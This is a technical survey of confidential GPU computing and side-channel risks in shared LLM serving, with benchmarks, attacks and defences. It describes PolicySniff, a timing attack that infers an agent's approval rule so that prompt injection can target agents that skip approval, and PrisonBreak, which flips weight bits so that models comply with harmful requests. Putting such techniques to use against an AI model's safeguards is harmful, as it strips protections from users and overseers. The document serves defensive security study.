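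NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends confidential computing to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the system encrypts every connection across the CPUs, the GPUs and NVLink. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims nearly the same speed with encryption as without it, but independent benchmarks still need to confirm this.

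AMD contributes mainly through its CPUs, which can host the confidential virtual machines that control NVIDIA's GPUs. Its SEV-TIO technology is meant to let these virtual machines admit trusted devices. Chrapek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that NVIDIA's was the only trusted execution environment for accelerators entering the market on a large scale.

### Measured slowdowns

Benchmarks of confidential GPUs show performance losses ranging from unmeasurable to more than a third. The GPU's arithmetic is not the reason for this variation, since a large matrix multiplication on a B300 ran only 0.2% slower in confidential mode.

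Confidential computing reduced throughput by 4.4% to 7.5% when Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2 7B on a Hopper H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The loss shrank with larger batches or longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses in Google's cloud, equal to 15.0% and 17.5% of normal throughput for two models. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower, confidential throughput.

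The average loss of 17.5% in the same study can mislead operators planning for high load. The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reached its maximum throughput at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 in normal mode. At 32 requests, users typically waited 20.8 seconds for the first token in confidential mode, compared with 2.9 seconds in normal mode.

Serving software combines waiting requests into batches and changes the batch size as it runs, so the table gives the number of simultaneous requests where the study fixed it. Losses are shares of normal throughput.

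| Study | Hardware | Model | Load and settings | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama2 7B | Several batch sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| *The Serialized Bridge* | One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | 128 requests, default settings | 21.5% |
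| *The Serialized Bridge* | One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | 128 requests, one setting changed | 9.2% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B | 64 requests, standard software | 38.9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 requests, modified software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests, modified software | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests, modified software | 2.8–3.6% |
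| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Two models of about 40 billion parameters | Training | 10–13% |

Asad and Grunseid summarise the performance loss as 1% to 3% for a well-configured system. That range is fair for long answers, but in their tests MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 14% when answers had 256 tokens. The B300 results in *The Serialized Bridge* come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

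For small jobs, a tenant might not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2 7B on Intel CPUs in confidential mode and compared the cost per token with that of a confidential GPU. The GPU cost up to twice as much with short prompts and small batches, but about the same at a batch size of 128.

### Why transfers suffer most

With confidential computing on, copies from the virtual machine to a B300 GPU fell from 55 GB per second to 11. The speed was about the same on the much slower RTX Pro 6000, so the limit is the encrypted path, not the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one CPU core at a time encrypts data for each GPU, and that using more threads did not help.

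Small transfers are far less efficient than large ones, because each has a fixed set-up time. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, 64 MB transfers reached 9.64 GB per second and 4 KB transfers only 0.13. Moving one gigabyte therefore takes

1 GB ÷ 9.64 GB/s ≈ 0.1 seconds in large pieces, or

1 GB ÷ 0.13 GB/s ≈ 7.7 seconds in small ones.

Serving software normally hides transfer time by copying data while the GPU computes. In confidential mode, a program that requests such a background copy has to wait for it to finish. Copies also run one at a time. *The Serialized Bridge* reports that 16 streams of tiny copies together ran no faster than one stream.

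Starting a GPU kernel takes longer too, because the command has to travel through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 extra microseconds per launch. With vLLM, a widely used serving program, a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model needed about 185 launches for each step of text generation:

185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

This closely matches the measured increase, from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds per step. The batch size was eight, and a larger batch would spread the same delay over more requests.

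*The Serialized Bridge* gives a different explanation for vLLM's slowdown. In its tests on a B300, 1,138 small copies, which each took 1,389 microseconds instead of 32, accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost, and launches accounted for almost none. The two studies used different models and GPUs, so both explanations may be right. Both imply that software should cross between the CPU and the GPU less often.

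Programmers can reduce the slowdown from confidential mode by using a CUDA graph, which records a sequence of GPU kernels and launches them with one command. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long without a graph but only 1.04 times as long with one. Programmers can also move the wait for each copy to a separate CPU thread so that the main program can continue. Asad and Grunseid used this method to bring the performance loss on one GPU below 1%.

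The simplest change is to turn off a vLLM feature that prepares the next step while the last result is still being copied. This feature speeds up normal GPUs but slowed the confidential B300. Turning it off raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 in normal mode.

Work that moves large amounts of data remains the worst case. A model stores intermediate results for earlier text to avoid recomputing them. On the B300, reloading 1.1 GiB of these results from main memory increased the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Changing the same vLLM setting reduced it to 413. Loading GPT-OSS-120B, a 59 GiB model, in confidential mode took 287 seconds with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with one designed for that mode, a large saving for providers that often switch models.

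In systems with several GPUs, encrypting NVLink traffic adds a delay that software changes cannot remove. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 11% to 18% and made small writes take about four times as long. They report that it slowed the operation that combines results from all GPUs by about 10%, but the speeds they list, 185 GB per second without encryption and 156 with it, differ by 16%.

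The effect depends on how a service divides its model. If it splits each layer across several GPUs, they have to exchange results after every layer. MiniMax-M2.7 ran partly this way on four GPUs, and its loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. For a larger Qwen model whose attention layers were not divided, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% as prompts lengthened.

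Slow transfers reduce performance more on faster GPUs. With the same software and model, the loss was about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000 but about 26% on the B300, which finishes the computation sooner and then has to wait for the same transfers.

A longer-term remedy is to let the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly, which would remove the staging buffers. Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO are designed to allow this once the virtual machine has verified the GPU, with hardware encrypting the PCIe connection. Linux gained its first support in February 2026, but Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still used staging buffers with NVIDIA's 590 driver.

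### What the operator can still observe and change

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* examines six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. The main contents were encrypted wherever the team could check, but NVIDIA left some of the surrounding information exposed.

The most serious gap was in the messages between the driver and the GSP. Their contents are encrypted, but the host can read how many messages are waiting and which comes next. It can also change the pointers that mark the next message, which could make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. The researchers did not use this to reveal data, but they recommend encrypting the pointers as well.

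Erasing memory has a similar weakness. SEC2 checks that each erase command came from the driver, so the host cannot alter it. But SEC2 cannot encrypt data, and its completion signal is unprotected. A dishonest host could perhaps fake this signal and make the driver reuse memory too early, although the team did not demonstrate this.

Transfer times also reveal information about the size of the data. Among 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or fewer. Encryption also does not hide when a model sends each piece of an answer, so an operator may be able to estimate the answer's length. NVIDIA limits some timing measurements from inside the GPU by disabling precise timers and profiling tools in confidential mode.

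The team could not assess how CUDA protects GPU programs and their data because CUDA is closed source. An outside review would be most useful here because this route carries prompts and model weights. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA.

According to *The Serialized Bridge*, a tenant using Blackwell's multi-GPU mode can attest the virtual machine and the GPUs but not Fabric Manager, the host program that divides the GPUs into groups. Attestation also does not cover Fabric Manager's settings or the switches' routing tables, so a dishonest operator could misdirect traffic between GPUs. Because Blackwell encrypts that traffic, this should disrupt the tenant's work without exposing the data.

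Protected PCIe sends data through the switches in plain text, although NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* checks that the switches and their layout match the expected configuration. A tenant worried about taps on the cables is better off with Blackwell.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack that undermines attestation. They built a device that sits between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory and records the traffic. Earlier researchers had estimated that such a set-up would cost about $170,000, but this device used second-hand parts and cost less than $1,000. That is also a reason not to assume that tapping NVLink is too expensive for attackers.

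The recorded data was encrypted deterministically, so the team could use repeated patterns to recover the key that an Intel processor uses to sign its reports. The processor was fully updated, and Intel's checks rated it completely trustworthy. With the key, the team could sign false reports on any computer, including unprotected ones. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the time needed as about 15 minutes.

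The attack did not tamper with a GPU or its keys. A GPU's report proves that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is in confidential mode, but the tenant relies on software in the virtual machine to confirm that this GPU is the one running the workload. Only the CPU's report verifies that software. With a forged CPU report, the team could present an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. They ran two applications, including an interface to a language model, without any trusted execution environment and still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

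The team also recovered signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on a recent AMD server chip, even though the program using the keys was constant-time. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature was on, but it only stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, not someone who taps the memory connection.

The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) says there is no evidence that anyone has used TEE.fail outside research. It adds that software could reduce the risk from deterministic encryption, but probably at a high cost. Intel told the researchers that a processor update cannot change how its existing chips encrypt memory.

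Intel and AMD both replied that their products do not promise to stop such attacks. Intel's reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), says the research does not change the company's position on physical attacks. AMD's reply, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says the company plans no countermeasures. This leaves a gap in NVIDIA's system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes NVIDIA's design as assuming that an attacker may have physical access to the host and may tap the PCIe connection, but the GPU depends on a CPU whose maker does not promise to stop physical attacks.

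Vera Rubin uses NVIDIA's own CPUs, so its tenants should not depend on Intel's or AMD's keys. But encrypting every connection is not enough to prevent a similar attack, because the memory that the researchers tapped was also encrypted.

### Which customers are exposed

The most exposed customers are those using networks that let anyone contribute a computer, as many blockchain projects do. These networks rely on attestation because they don't know who owns the machines, and an owner has unlimited time to tap their own server. Chuang and colleagues showed weaknesses in BuilderNet, which prepares blocks for the Ethereum blockchain, and in dstack, Phala Network's software for running containers in confidential virtual machines.

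Customers face a similar risk if they rent GPUs from small or unfamiliar providers, or if they chose confidential computing because they expect the provider itself to attack them, possibly under government pressure. A few minutes alone in the server room could be enough to carry out the attack.

If customers of a large cloud company trust the locks, guards and staff inside its data centre, confidential computing still protects them against a remote administrator, an intruder who takes over the hypervisor, or another tenant who escapes from a container. It would probably have limited the damage in an intrusion like the one at NHN Cloud, where the attackers came in over the network.

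Even these customers should not accept every report with a valid Intel signature. An attacker can use a key stolen from one server to make a fake machine anywhere appear genuine, and could then pose as the cloud company by redirecting a customer's connection. Some blockchain projects are adding checks that a processor is in a known data centre, or are accepting only specific processors from an approved list. These checks make stolen keys much less useful, but the customer then has to trust whoever compiles the list and guards the data centre.

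## Protecting models and prompts on shared GPUs

Confidential computing hides the contents of prompts and weights, but not how long the GPU works on them. That time depends on the sizes of a model's layers, the parts of the model that run and the length of each answer. A company that runs a language model can hide some of this information by changing its serving software, which receives prompts and schedules work on the GPU. This software also has to keep customers' prompts apart and detect changes to the weights.

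### What a model's work reveals

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and the sizes of the matrices follow from the model's design. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, give an example from an attack on CPUs. If an attacker learns that a layer of an image classifier uses a 64 × 576 matrix and that its input has 64 channels, the width of the layer's filter must be

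√(576 ÷ 64) = 3 pixels.

Clues like this reduced the possible designs of one classifier, VGG-16, from 5.4 trillion to 16.

A model's design can be a trade secret, and knowing it also helps with other attacks. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices* (2019) reports on attacks that alter inputs to make a model give an answer the attacker chose. These succeeded 14.6% to 25.5% of the time without knowledge of the model's design and 75.9% with it.

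Leaky DNN (2020) was an early attack of this kind on shared GPUs. Kim and colleagues report that the attacker used one virtual machine while another trained a neural network on the same GPU. NVIDIA had already restricted access to the performance counters, so the attacker installed an older driver that still allowed it. The counters revealed design settings of three networks, including VGG-16. Mohammadi and colleagues instead attribute the leak to delays when the GPU switches between programs. Kim and colleagues' account is more specific, but both could be true if the attacker used the switches to read the counters more often.

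Kim and colleagues' attack, TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, needs no counters. It identified which of 20 image models a victim was training, with an F1 score of 94.4%. NVIDIA told the team that such leaks are hard to eliminate without losing a lot of speed, and recommended MIG or confidential computing for sensitive work.

Mixture-of-experts models can reveal the text itself. Each of their layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V2 Lite picks 6 of 64, which allows

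64! ÷ (6! × 58!) ≈ 75 million

combinations in a single layer. A vocabulary has far fewer tokens than that, so the choice of experts can say a lot about the token.

In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) exploited this on an RTX A6000. They estimated how many tokens of a prompt each expert handled and used these counts to identify, with 99.8% accuracy, which of 116 illnesses a medical record mentioned. They also tracked the experts through the GPU's TLB while the model generated its answers, and recovered 82.5% of the answers' tokens.

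The medical records followed a fixed template. With free text, accuracy was only 57% to 69%, even though the team directly recorded which experts the model used instead of inferring them through a side channel. A model with four experts per layer leaked much less. The attack on prompts also needs the performance counters, which current drivers normally reserve for administrators. Both attacks assume that the attacker and victim share a copy of the library that runs the model.

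### An agent's approval rule

PolicySniff, the November 2026 attack on an AI agent's approval rule, relies on the choice of experts. The rule determines whether the agent asks for approval before a consequential step, such as deleting files. An attacker who plans to plant malicious instructions in a web page would prefer agents that don't ask.

The model processes its instructions once and stores the intermediate results. When a task arrives, the model combines each task token with these results, so a rule in the instructions influences which experts the router picks. Because the software ran the experts separately, using more of them took longer. In one experiment, requests under the stricter rule finished 83 milliseconds sooner on average.

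The attacker uses the TIMESLICE-SANDWICH method to time the target agent twice on the same task. They average the two times and choose the rule whose average time in earlier test runs is closer to their average.

Fu and colleagues fixed their predictions for the main study before looking at the correct answers. The study covered 120 scenarios in six categories, such as deleting data and changing permissions. For actions that nobody had approved, the attack identified the rule with 94.2% accuracy. Accuracy was still 88.8% on tasks where the model made the same decision under both rules, so the attack can identify a rule even when the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal it.

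The attack depends on many favourable conditions. The attacker must know the rules, the tasks and the order of the requests, and must have done the earlier test runs on the same GPU. In the study, the agent handled one request at a time, no third tenant was using the GPU, and the only model tested was Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the attacker paused for five milliseconds between measurements to slow the agent less, accuracy fell to 62.5%, and the agent still took about 50% longer than normal. The team did not test whether knowing the rule makes a later attack on the agent more successful.

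An attacker in a different MIG instance detected nothing, so giving each tenant a separate instance should stop this attack.

### Guessing another customer's prompt

Serving software often saves the intermediate results for a prompt in a key-value (KV) cache. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the model can reuse those results and produce its first token sooner. This saves a lot of computation, because many prompts start with the same long instructions.

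A shared cache also lets one customer test guesses about another's prompt. Suppose a clinic has sent a prompt that begins "Anna Berg has diabetes". An attacker who sends versions of that sentence naming different illnesses may get the quickest reply for diabetes. The attacker needs only an ordinary account and runs no code on the GPU, so MIG and confidential computing don't help.

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested three published attacks of this kind. One attack, which looks for the next token of a secret among 467 candidates, succeeded for 92.4% of targets on a model with 14 billion parameters but only 6.2% on one with 1.8 billion. Larger models take longer to process a prompt, so a cached prompt saves more time and is easier to detect. Another attack used the order of replies instead of their exact timing and recovered 68% to 82% of its targets.

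The usual defence is to give each tenant a separate cache. Some serving software finds cached text by computing a hash for each block of tokens from its contents and the hash of the previous block. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) proposes starting this chain with a different secret value for each tenant. The same text then has different hashes for different tenants, so nobody can get a match from another tenant's prompt.

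Separate caches make the model process common instructions again for every customer. Addagada therefore suggests adding the secret value only where prompts begin to differ, and estimates that this keeps 93% of the cache's benefit. The software must then recognise where the common text ends. If it marks that point too late, private text stays in the shared part.

SafeKV, another design, uses a classifier to decide which prompts are sensitive and isolates only those. Yan and Zhang's Mirage keeps one cache for everyone but hides its effect when someone seems to be guessing. It counts how many new continuations customers try after the same sensitive text. Once there are too many, Mirage holds back the reply until

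max(*t*, *Q*),

where *t* is the time at which the first token is ready and *Q* is slightly more than the time within which 97% of uncached prompts get theirs. If *t* is 150 milliseconds and *Q* is 400, the customer waits 400. The GPU can work on other requests in the meantime. Mirage delays all later tokens by the same amount, so the gaps between them look normal. It also releases replies to simultaneous guesses in random order.

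The count falls by 0.5% per second. Two quick guesses raise it to 2, and it needs

ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.995) ≈ 138 seconds

to fall back to the limit of 1. An attacker can wait between guesses, but the victim's prompt may leave the cache before they finish.

| Defence | Highest success rate of the three attacks | Wait for the first token with public prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | Normal |
| Separate caches or secret values | 1.0% | 44–46% longer on the 14-billion-parameter model |
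| SafeKV | 2.0% | About normal, if the classifier runs in the background |
| Mirage | 0.4% | Within 1.5% of normal |

Mirage looks like the best choice in these tests, but separate caches give a stronger guarantee. Mirage normally allows one guess before it delays anything, and one guess is enough to reveal a secret that has only two possible values. It also ignores text the operator has marked as public, so it depends on someone classifying text correctly. An attacker can deliberately trigger the delay, which also slows responses for honest customers whose prompts start with the same text.

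### Fixed schedules and padding

Serving software can hide the choice of experts by always giving the GPU the same sequence of work. Fu and colleagues found that vLLM, which combines the experts' work into larger GPU kernels, launched the same 216 kernels in each of 360 steps of text generation. This is promising, but PolicySniff measures how the model reads a task, and the team did not check that in vLLM. The combined kernels also read only the chosen experts' weights, so an attacker who can observe the TLB may still learn something about the choice.

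Running every expert for every token would completely hide which experts the model chose, but for DeepSeek-V2 Lite it would take about 11 times as much computation in the experts (64 ÷ 6). Adding dummy work until every step looks equally busy takes less computation. When Fu and colleagues replayed the pattern of experts on a programmable chip, this padding reduced the accuracy of a power-measurement attack from 87.5% to 52.8%, close to guessing. It also more than doubled the time the chip spent on active work. Nobody has measured how much padding would slow a real GPU service.

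Keeping the approval rule out of the model is a better defence against PolicySniff. In another test, the model always proposed an action, and a separate program then decided whether it needed approval. The attack's accuracy on the cases it could classify fell from 95.8% to 47.4%. The decisions stayed correct, but the team had told the program what kind of action each task involved and whether someone had authorised it. A real agent would have to work this out itself, which can be difficult.

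Padding can also hide the length of an answer. If answers have between 1 and 1,024 tokens, all equally likely, their exact length reveals

log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

If the service extends each answer to a multiple of 128 tokens, only eight lengths are possible, so the length reveals log₂ 8 = 3 bits. This adds 63.5 tokens to the average answer, or about 12%. The GPU has to generate the extra tokens, because an attacker who times its kernels would notice if it stopped early. Short answers are slowed the most, since a 10-token reply takes as long as one with 128.

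Processing several prompts in one batch makes it harder to tell which activity belongs to which customer, and usually makes the service faster. The service can also hide how many customers are active by filling empty places in the batch with dummy prompts. But customers in the same batch can sometimes affect each other. Fu and colleagues cite an attack on models whose experts choose tokens from the whole batch, so one customer's text can change how the model handles another's.

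### Noise and disguised models

Yan and Zhang point out that adding random delays to replies, which seems simpler than padding, hides the cache completely only if quick replies become as slow as the slowest uncached ones, giving up a saving of as much as 73%. Smaller delays only make the attacker collect more measurements.

Other programs on the GPU also add noise. Kim and colleagues ran up to three of them alongside the victim. The attacker's classifier still had an F1 score of about 86% when the number of programs was the same as in training. When the number changed, the score averaged 68% and fell to 50% in the worst case, still well above the 5% expected from guessing among 20 models. Attackers can often use nvidia-smi to see how many programs are running, and could train a separate classifier for each number.

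An owner can also disguise the model's design by adding layers that do nothing or by enlarging existing ones. The 3 × 3 filter from the earlier example could become a 5 × 5 filter with zeros around the edge. The layer would produce the same result, but its matrix would grow to 64 × 1,600 and suggest the wrong design:

√(1,600 ÷ 64) = 5.

The layer would also need about 2.8 times as much arithmetic (1,600 ÷ 576). Disguising a few small layers takes less computation, but it leaves the rest of the design visible and doesn't protect customers' prompts.

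### Detecting changed weights

GPUHammer made image classifiers useless, which an owner would soon notice. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker can do subtler damage. Language models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but by changing 5 to 25 bits, out of billions, the team made ten open models comply with 80% to 98% of such requests in a standard test.

A later version of the paper includes a Rowhammer attack on an RTX A6000 with ECC off. After the attack, five models complied with 69% to 91% of the requests, while their scores on ordinary tasks fell by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Users and quality tests could miss such a small drop.

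Keeping the weights private gives only limited protection, because many private models are based on open ones. When the team chose the bits using one model and changed the same bits in a closely related model, the second model complied with 49% of harmful requests in one case and 70% in another. The attack worked much less well on less similar models.

Some defences tolerate changed bits instead of detecting them. Before each answer, the software can force any out-of-range weight back into its layer's original range. This reduced compliance from 87% to 10%, about the same as for undamaged models. But an attacker who knew about the defence could choose changes within the range, which raised compliance again, to 70%.

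Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the damage from each bit flip. A flip can change an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, but it can multiply a 16-bit floating-point weight by 65,536. After bit flips, one model complied with 36.5% of harmful requests in the 8-bit format, compared with about 90% in floating-point formats. The researchers limited their search for suitable bits in this test, so more flips might raise the 8-bit figure. Other methods train the model to withstand errors, but retraining a large language model is expensive, and most of these methods were designed for image classifiers.

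A model's owner can divide its weights into blocks, hash each block and sign the list of hashes. A 14 GB model in 16 MB blocks has 875 hashes, which take up only 28 KB at 32 bytes each. The server checks the signature and the hashes when it loads the model, which catches an altered or replaced file regardless of which weights the attacker changed.

Checking the signature on a model's weights only at loading doesn't catch a bit that flips later, so the server has to keep checking the blocks of weights in GPU memory. If the serving software rearranges or compresses the weights while loading them, as it often does, it needs to compute new hashes from the converted weights before it accepts any prompts.

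Coalson and colleagues write that checking a whole model adds high overhead, but reading the weights once a minute would use only about 0.01% of the GPU's memory bandwidth, plus some computation to hash them. The model could still give unsafe answers for up to a minute before the server detects the problem.

A cryptographic hash is a safer checksum than an XOR of all the weights, because with XOR, two flips in the same position of two different weights cancel out. Since the attacker is flipping bits in GPU memory, the server should keep the list elsewhere. It should also check the GPU's program code, because GPUBreach disabled models by changing one instruction in a library.

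Regularly reloading the weights removes any changes, even undetected ones, but the copy must come from a verified file. A B300 can copy 14 GB in about 0.25 seconds in normal mode, at 55 GB per second, and in 1.3 seconds in confidential mode, at 11 GB per second. Some systems move an idle model to main memory and back to make room for others, but this preserves any flipped bits.

Reloading alone is weak against an attacker who can repeat the attack, and GPUThor takes only about a minute with ECC off. Reloading works better with hashes, because the server can then reload a damaged block at once and warn the operator, who can remove the attacker's program.

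### A medical assistant in the cloud

Suppose a company has trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on its own medical data and rents GPUs to offer the model to clinics. The company wants to keep both the weights and the clinics' prompts private.

The model would fit into a 20 GB MIG instance, which is the cheapest choice. But another tenant on the same GPU might identify the open model it is based on and measure the length of its answers, so the company rents a whole H100 in a confidential virtual machine. Confidential mode reduces throughput a little, but paying for the unused part of the GPU probably costs more. The company uploads the weights encrypted and releases the key only after checking attestation reports from the CPU and the GPU.

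Each prompt has 1,800 tokens of common instructions and 200 tokens about a patient. The company keeps one cache of the instructions for all clinics and caches everything after them separately for each clinic. It can then skip 90% of the processing for a clinic's first prompt, and no clinic can test guesses about another's patients. The instructions must not contain secrets, because customers may be able to detect their contents.

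The company processes prompts in batches, pads answers to a multiple of 128 tokens, and sends them in equal-sized pieces at regular intervals. Otherwise, the cloud provider could learn the length of the answers from the encrypted network traffic. Clinics wait a little longer for short answers as a result.

The company checks the weights once a minute and reloads any damaged block. No other tenant can run programs on this GPU, so a Rowhammer attack is unlikely, but the check also catches memory faults and mistakes by the company's own staff. If the company later moves to a shared GPU to save money, the check will become much more important.

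### What each defence does against each attacker

The medical company trusts its cloud provider to guard the building. Otherwise, it would have to consider attackers who can touch or approach the hardware. The method in *Hermes Attack* (2020) rebuilds a complete model from unencrypted traffic between the CPU and the GPU. *BarraCUDA* describes how to extract weights from NVIDIA's small Jetson computers by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, this took about 15 million recordings over ten days. The method in *Peering Inside the Black Box* recovers only a model's design, but it works from several metres away and through walls.

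The table rates each mechanism on its own against the threat in the second column. "Misses" includes cases where the attacker can switch the mechanism off or bypass it.

| Mechanism | Threat | Another tenant or customer | Operator | Attacker with physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing memory | Reading leftover data | Stops, if it covers every kind of memory | Misses | Misses |
| Bounds checks | Writing outside a buffer | Weakens | Misses | Misses |
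| Containers and driver updates | Taking over the host | Weakens | Misses | Misses |
| IOMMU | Reaching the host's memory through the GPU | Weakens | Misses | Misses |
| Constant-time code | Recovering keys from timing | Stops | Misses | Misses |
| MIG | Spying within one GPU | Weakens | Misses | Misses |
| Whole GPU for one tenant | Spying within one GPU | Stops | Misses | Misses |
| Hiding counters and power readings | Spying through the driver | Weakens | Misses | Misses |
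| ECC | Rowhammer | Weakens | Misses | Misses |
| Memory encryption with integrity trees (research designs) | Reading or changing memory chips | Weakens Rowhammer | Misses | Stops |
| Confidential computing | Reading prompts and weights from the host | Stops, even after a tenant takes over the host | Stops | Weakens |
| Separate prompt caches | Guessing other customers' prompts | Stops | Misses | Misses |
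| Fixed schedules and padding | Inferring prompts or answer lengths | Weakens | Weakens, with confidential computing | Weakens |
| Hashes and reloading | Changing weights | Weakens | Misses, unless the check runs in a confidential virtual machine | Weakens |
| Locked rooms and shielding | Probes and antennas | Misses | Misses | Weakens |
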